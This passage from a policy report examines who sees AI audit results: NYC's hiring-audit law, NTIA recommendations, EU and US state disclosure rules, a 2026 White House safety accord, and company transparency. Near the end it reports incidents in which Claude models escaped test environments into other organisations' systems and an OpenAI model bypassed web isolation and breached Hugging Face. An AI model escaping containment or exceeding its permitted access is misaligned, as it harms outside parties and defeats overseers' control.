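Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 116 audits came from 44 reports and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, which counted individual ratios, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single one below 0.8 puts the whole audit in the 53%.

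The figure is also indirect evidence about training to the test. Vendors knew the formula and the 0.8 threshold, and had a strong incentive to reach it. If many of them were adjusting their tools to do so, they had limited success. The posted results may even overstate that success, since employers with bad results were probably less likely to post them.

Gerchick and colleagues found more support for BSA's complaint about standards. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor compares each group with the most successful one, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1 because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. The city lets auditors use "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Cen and Alur likewise observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that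 the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the highest rate for any group was 45%. The group's impact ratio is 40% divided by 45%, or 0.89. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belonged to that group, its selection rate could be from 40 out of 150 to 90 out of 150, and its impact ratio from 0.59 to 1.33. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

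Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims, such as one vendor's statement that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The lack of published failures could mean that the auditor was lenient, that clients hid their failures, or that the tools were good. Outsiders could not have asked which explanation was right if the reports had been confidential.

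### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department struggled to spot violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

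The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but it received only two complaints in two years. Applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them can't complain about it.

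New York's law has been hard to implement, as BSA warned it would be. This doesn't strengthen the case for self-certification, because the law's main weakness has been that companies decide for themselves whether it applies, and the city rarely checks. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and in a standard format. Employers could then no longer quietly replace or remove a bad result.

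That would not remove the fear of lawsuits. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, or legal protection, to employers that publish audits under a local law. The Chamber's comment had asked for a similar protection, a defence in bias cases for companies that test their own systems and take steps to fix what they find. Such a defence could make companies more willing to look for problems and publish them, but it might also make it harder for rejected applicants to win a case using evidence from the audits.

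## How the NTIA and later disclosure rules treated the arguments

The NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024, nine months after the comment period closed. It accepted much of the companies' argument for protecting secrets, but still recommended that federal agencies require outside evaluation of some high-risk AI systems.

Goodman describes two ways information can reach outsiders. A company can "push" it out, for example in a model card, or outsiders can "pull" it from a system they have permission to examine. Pulling would be subject to "valid intellectual property, privacy, and security protections", and the recommendations put similar limits on access for researchers, evaluators and regulators. The word "valid" implies that a company's claim to secrecy could fail, but Goodman doesn't say in that passage who would decide whether a claim is valid.

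Goodman wanted the audience for information that companies push out to depend on its content. The public should get some of it, while sensitive details might go only to groups trusted to safeguard them, including the government. Goodman's example of a confidential disclosure is information about large training runs, which Anthropic had also wanted to keep from the public.

Two other commenters argued for secrecy. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, warned of a "chilling effect" if transparency rules exposed firms' know-how, and the law firm DLA Piper said that bad actors can more easily manipulate a more transparent model. Goodman cites both as evidence of real trade-offs. Their objections concerned a system's data and inner logic, so they don't apply well to a test score.

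Goodman also conceded the industry's point about standards. In passages that BSA later quoted, the NTIA called the "current dearth of consensus technical standards" a barrier to assurance and said that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. But it said government agencies should work to close the gap by helping write guidelines for audits, funding test datasets and computing power, and building enough expertise of their own to act as a backstop if private auditors do poor work.

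The lack of standards also counted against leaving disclosure to companies. Google's model card for PaLM 2, the model behind its Bard chatbot, covered intended uses and known limitations but had little on training data, and Google had released no card for Bard itself. BLOOMZ, a model from the BigScience research project, came with a model card, a separate data card and a technical paper. Goodman wrote that such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". A reader of the PaLM 2 card can't tell whether Google was hiding something or just wrote a short card. Goodman concluded that disclosure at a company's discretion is less useful than standard, regular disclosure. This conclusion also weighs against any exception that companies apply to themselves.

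### What the NTIA recommended

Three of the eight recommendations bear on who sees audit results:

- Federal agencies should require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems "as needed", in some cases both before release and afterwards.
- Agencies should work with companies and others on standard disclosures about matters including performance and testing. These would go to "relevant audiences", in some cases including the public.
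- The government should be able to maintain registries of high-risk AI deployments, adverse incidents and audits.

In a fact sheet issued with the report, the NTIA (2024) put the first of these more strongly, writing that agencies "should require" independent audits of high-risk systems. It left out the report's qualifier "as needed", which gives agencies much more room to require nothing.

None of the three would require audit results to be public. A registry might hold full reports or only a list of which systems had been audited. BSA lost on compulsory audits, at least on paper, while Anthropic's idea of disclosure with a confidentiality exception survived largely unchanged.

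The recommendations had little direct effect. Several built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September 2026 Congress was still at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

### BSA's 2024 case against mandatory audits

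BSA restated its position in October 2024, after legislators in Congress, California and Canada had proposed mandatory third-party audits. *Enhancing AI Accountability* accepts that some companies may want a voluntary audit for commercial reasons, but opposes any mandate until there are international standards to audit against. Even then, it says, legislators should consider the effect on small companies and the supply of data and computing power.

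The argument is more detailed than in 2023. In US financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers audit firms, inspects their work and disciplines them. AI auditing had no comparable body. Few people were able to audit a complex AI system, and a company's own staff might know the product better than an outside auditor would. Small firms could do an impact assessment with existing employees but might struggle to pay an outsider.

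On confidentiality, BSA now focused on what auditors would see. A developer might have to hand over large amounts of personal data to an auditor with weak security, which would give criminals another place to steal it from. This is a serious objection to careless access, but BSA itself notes that the accountants' professional body requires members to keep client information confidential. If that rule works for a bank's books, a similar one could work for a model's training data.

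BSA did not repeat its 2023 prediction that publication makes companies examine themselves less thoroughly, and it pointed to transparency reports and model cards as useful supplements to regulation. It may still have held this view, since it was now discussing compulsory audits.

Part of BSA's condition has since been met. The draft standard it mentioned, ISO/IEC 42006, became final in July 2025. But the standard sets requirements for bodies that certify how a company manages AI, and doesn't cover how to test whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

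### The disclosure rules in Europe, California and New York

Legislators elsewhere had to decide the questions the NTIA left open. The table compares four sets of rules as of December 2026. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including their recommendation algorithms. The other three cover developers of the most powerful AI models.

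| Rules | What the company publishes | What goes only to the authority | Grounds for withholding | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Services Act | The outside auditor's report, the company's response and its risk assessment | Complete versions of any redacted reports, with reasons | Confidential information, security of the service, public security, harm to users | In force |
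| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety chapter | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and model reports | Sensitive commercial information, effectiveness of safeguards | Voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it are in force |
| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework, and summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments for each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | In force since January 2026 |
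| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incident reports, due within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Only the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish an outside auditor's report. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. The company may redact "confidential information," a ground as broad as the one Anthropic proposed in 2023. Regulators, but not the public, receive the redacted passages and the company's reasons for removing them, so the public has to trust regulators to challenge weak reasons.

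The EU's code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers send their own reports to the EU's AI Office, along with any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, a condition that a developer could read narrowly.

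California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits and publication of a redacted report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires no audit. Large developers must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments, and may lawfully report that none did. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies some reason to avoid the kind of flattering summaries published under New York City's hiring law.

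SB 53 also requires more openness about redactions than the EU code does. A developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. This partly meets the rule Canetti and colleagues wanted in 2023, which would have made companies substantiate each claim of secrecy. But the developer does not have to show that no workaround exists, and nobody outside the company routinely sees the unredacted version.

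All four sets of rules accept commercial secrecy and security as reasons to withhold information, but none lists candour or the immaturity of standards. The candour argument may still have had some influence on their design, because the EU code and the state laws let developers keep full assessments out of public view. An employee at a Californian developer can write a blunt internal memo knowing the public will probably see only a summary. The Digital Services Act protects candour less, because platforms have to publish their risk assessments, with redactions.

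### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies are to have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

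So the auditor's findings go to the company's own directors. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes publishing the findings or sending them to the government. Oddly, given the 2023 comments, six of the largest developers have now agreed to the kind of outside audit that BSA thought too immature to require, but they are keeping the results about as private as the internal assessments BSA preferred.

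The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't contradict BSA's objection to mandates. If the audits turn out to be good, it will weaken the claim that no workable audit is possible yet. It also suggests that the companies think they can manage the risk of auditors leaking secrets, since they choose the auditors and can write the contracts.

The accord set no dates, but after meeting the administration's AI task force in early December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They are also to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by that date, with minimum internal standards to follow by 31 January 2027. The board committees should "aim" to meet by then too. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

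Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls while another hired an unconnected firm and gave it full access, and both would have kept the promise. The criticism is sound, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications. It matters more when the reports are private, because outsiders can't compare the two companies' auditors. Desai wants reports to set out their scope, limits and material findings clearly enough for regulators, customers and boards to judge them.

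The accord has no enforcement mechanism either. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the administration announced nothing to uphold it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But a law that copied the four layers exactly would still not give the public the auditors' findings.

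SB 53 would require a developer to publicly disclose an auditor's involvement and summarise the results if it used the auditor's work to assess a new model's catastrophic risks. That duty might not cover an audit of whether internal controls work.

### What the companies publish now

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their stated policy within weeks of the comment deadline. In July 2023 they were among seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to publish reports on all significant new models. Under the terms Goodman quotes, the reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Companies would publish tests for dangerous capabilities only to the extent that this was "responsible", which each company defined for itself.

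Microsoft has published an annual report on responsible AI since May 2024. The second, from June 2025, deals mostly with how the company governs and reviews its products and contains less about what testers found in particular systems. It goes beyond the transparency notes Microsoft was promoting in 2023, but it is a poor substitute for an audit report.

Google now publishes model cards and, for its most capable models, separate reports on dangerous capabilities. It published both for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and said that outside groups, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had tested the model. But it published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. Google still seems to hold its 2023 view that experts should get more detail than the public.

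Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most about failures. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to Mascellino. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in August that a model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and then breached the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents had outside victims who might have gone public anyway, so disclosing them is weaker evidence of openness than publishing a bad test result that nobody else knew about.

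With each other's permission, the two companies also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models in early summer 2025. In August both published what they found, including unflattering results. The tests covered models that customers could already use, and the companies exchanged no weights, so the exercise doesn't disprove Anthropic's 2023 worry that audits could leak secrets. But it shows that direct competitors can publish findings about each other without revealing how they train their models.

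Outside evaluators still don't always control what they publish. The nonprofit METR, which grew out of ARC's evaluation work, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had received sensitive information unavailable to ordinary customers, including access to the model's reasoning. The arrangement resembles the "clean room" audit that Anthropic proposed in 2023, except that OpenAI could veto the report.
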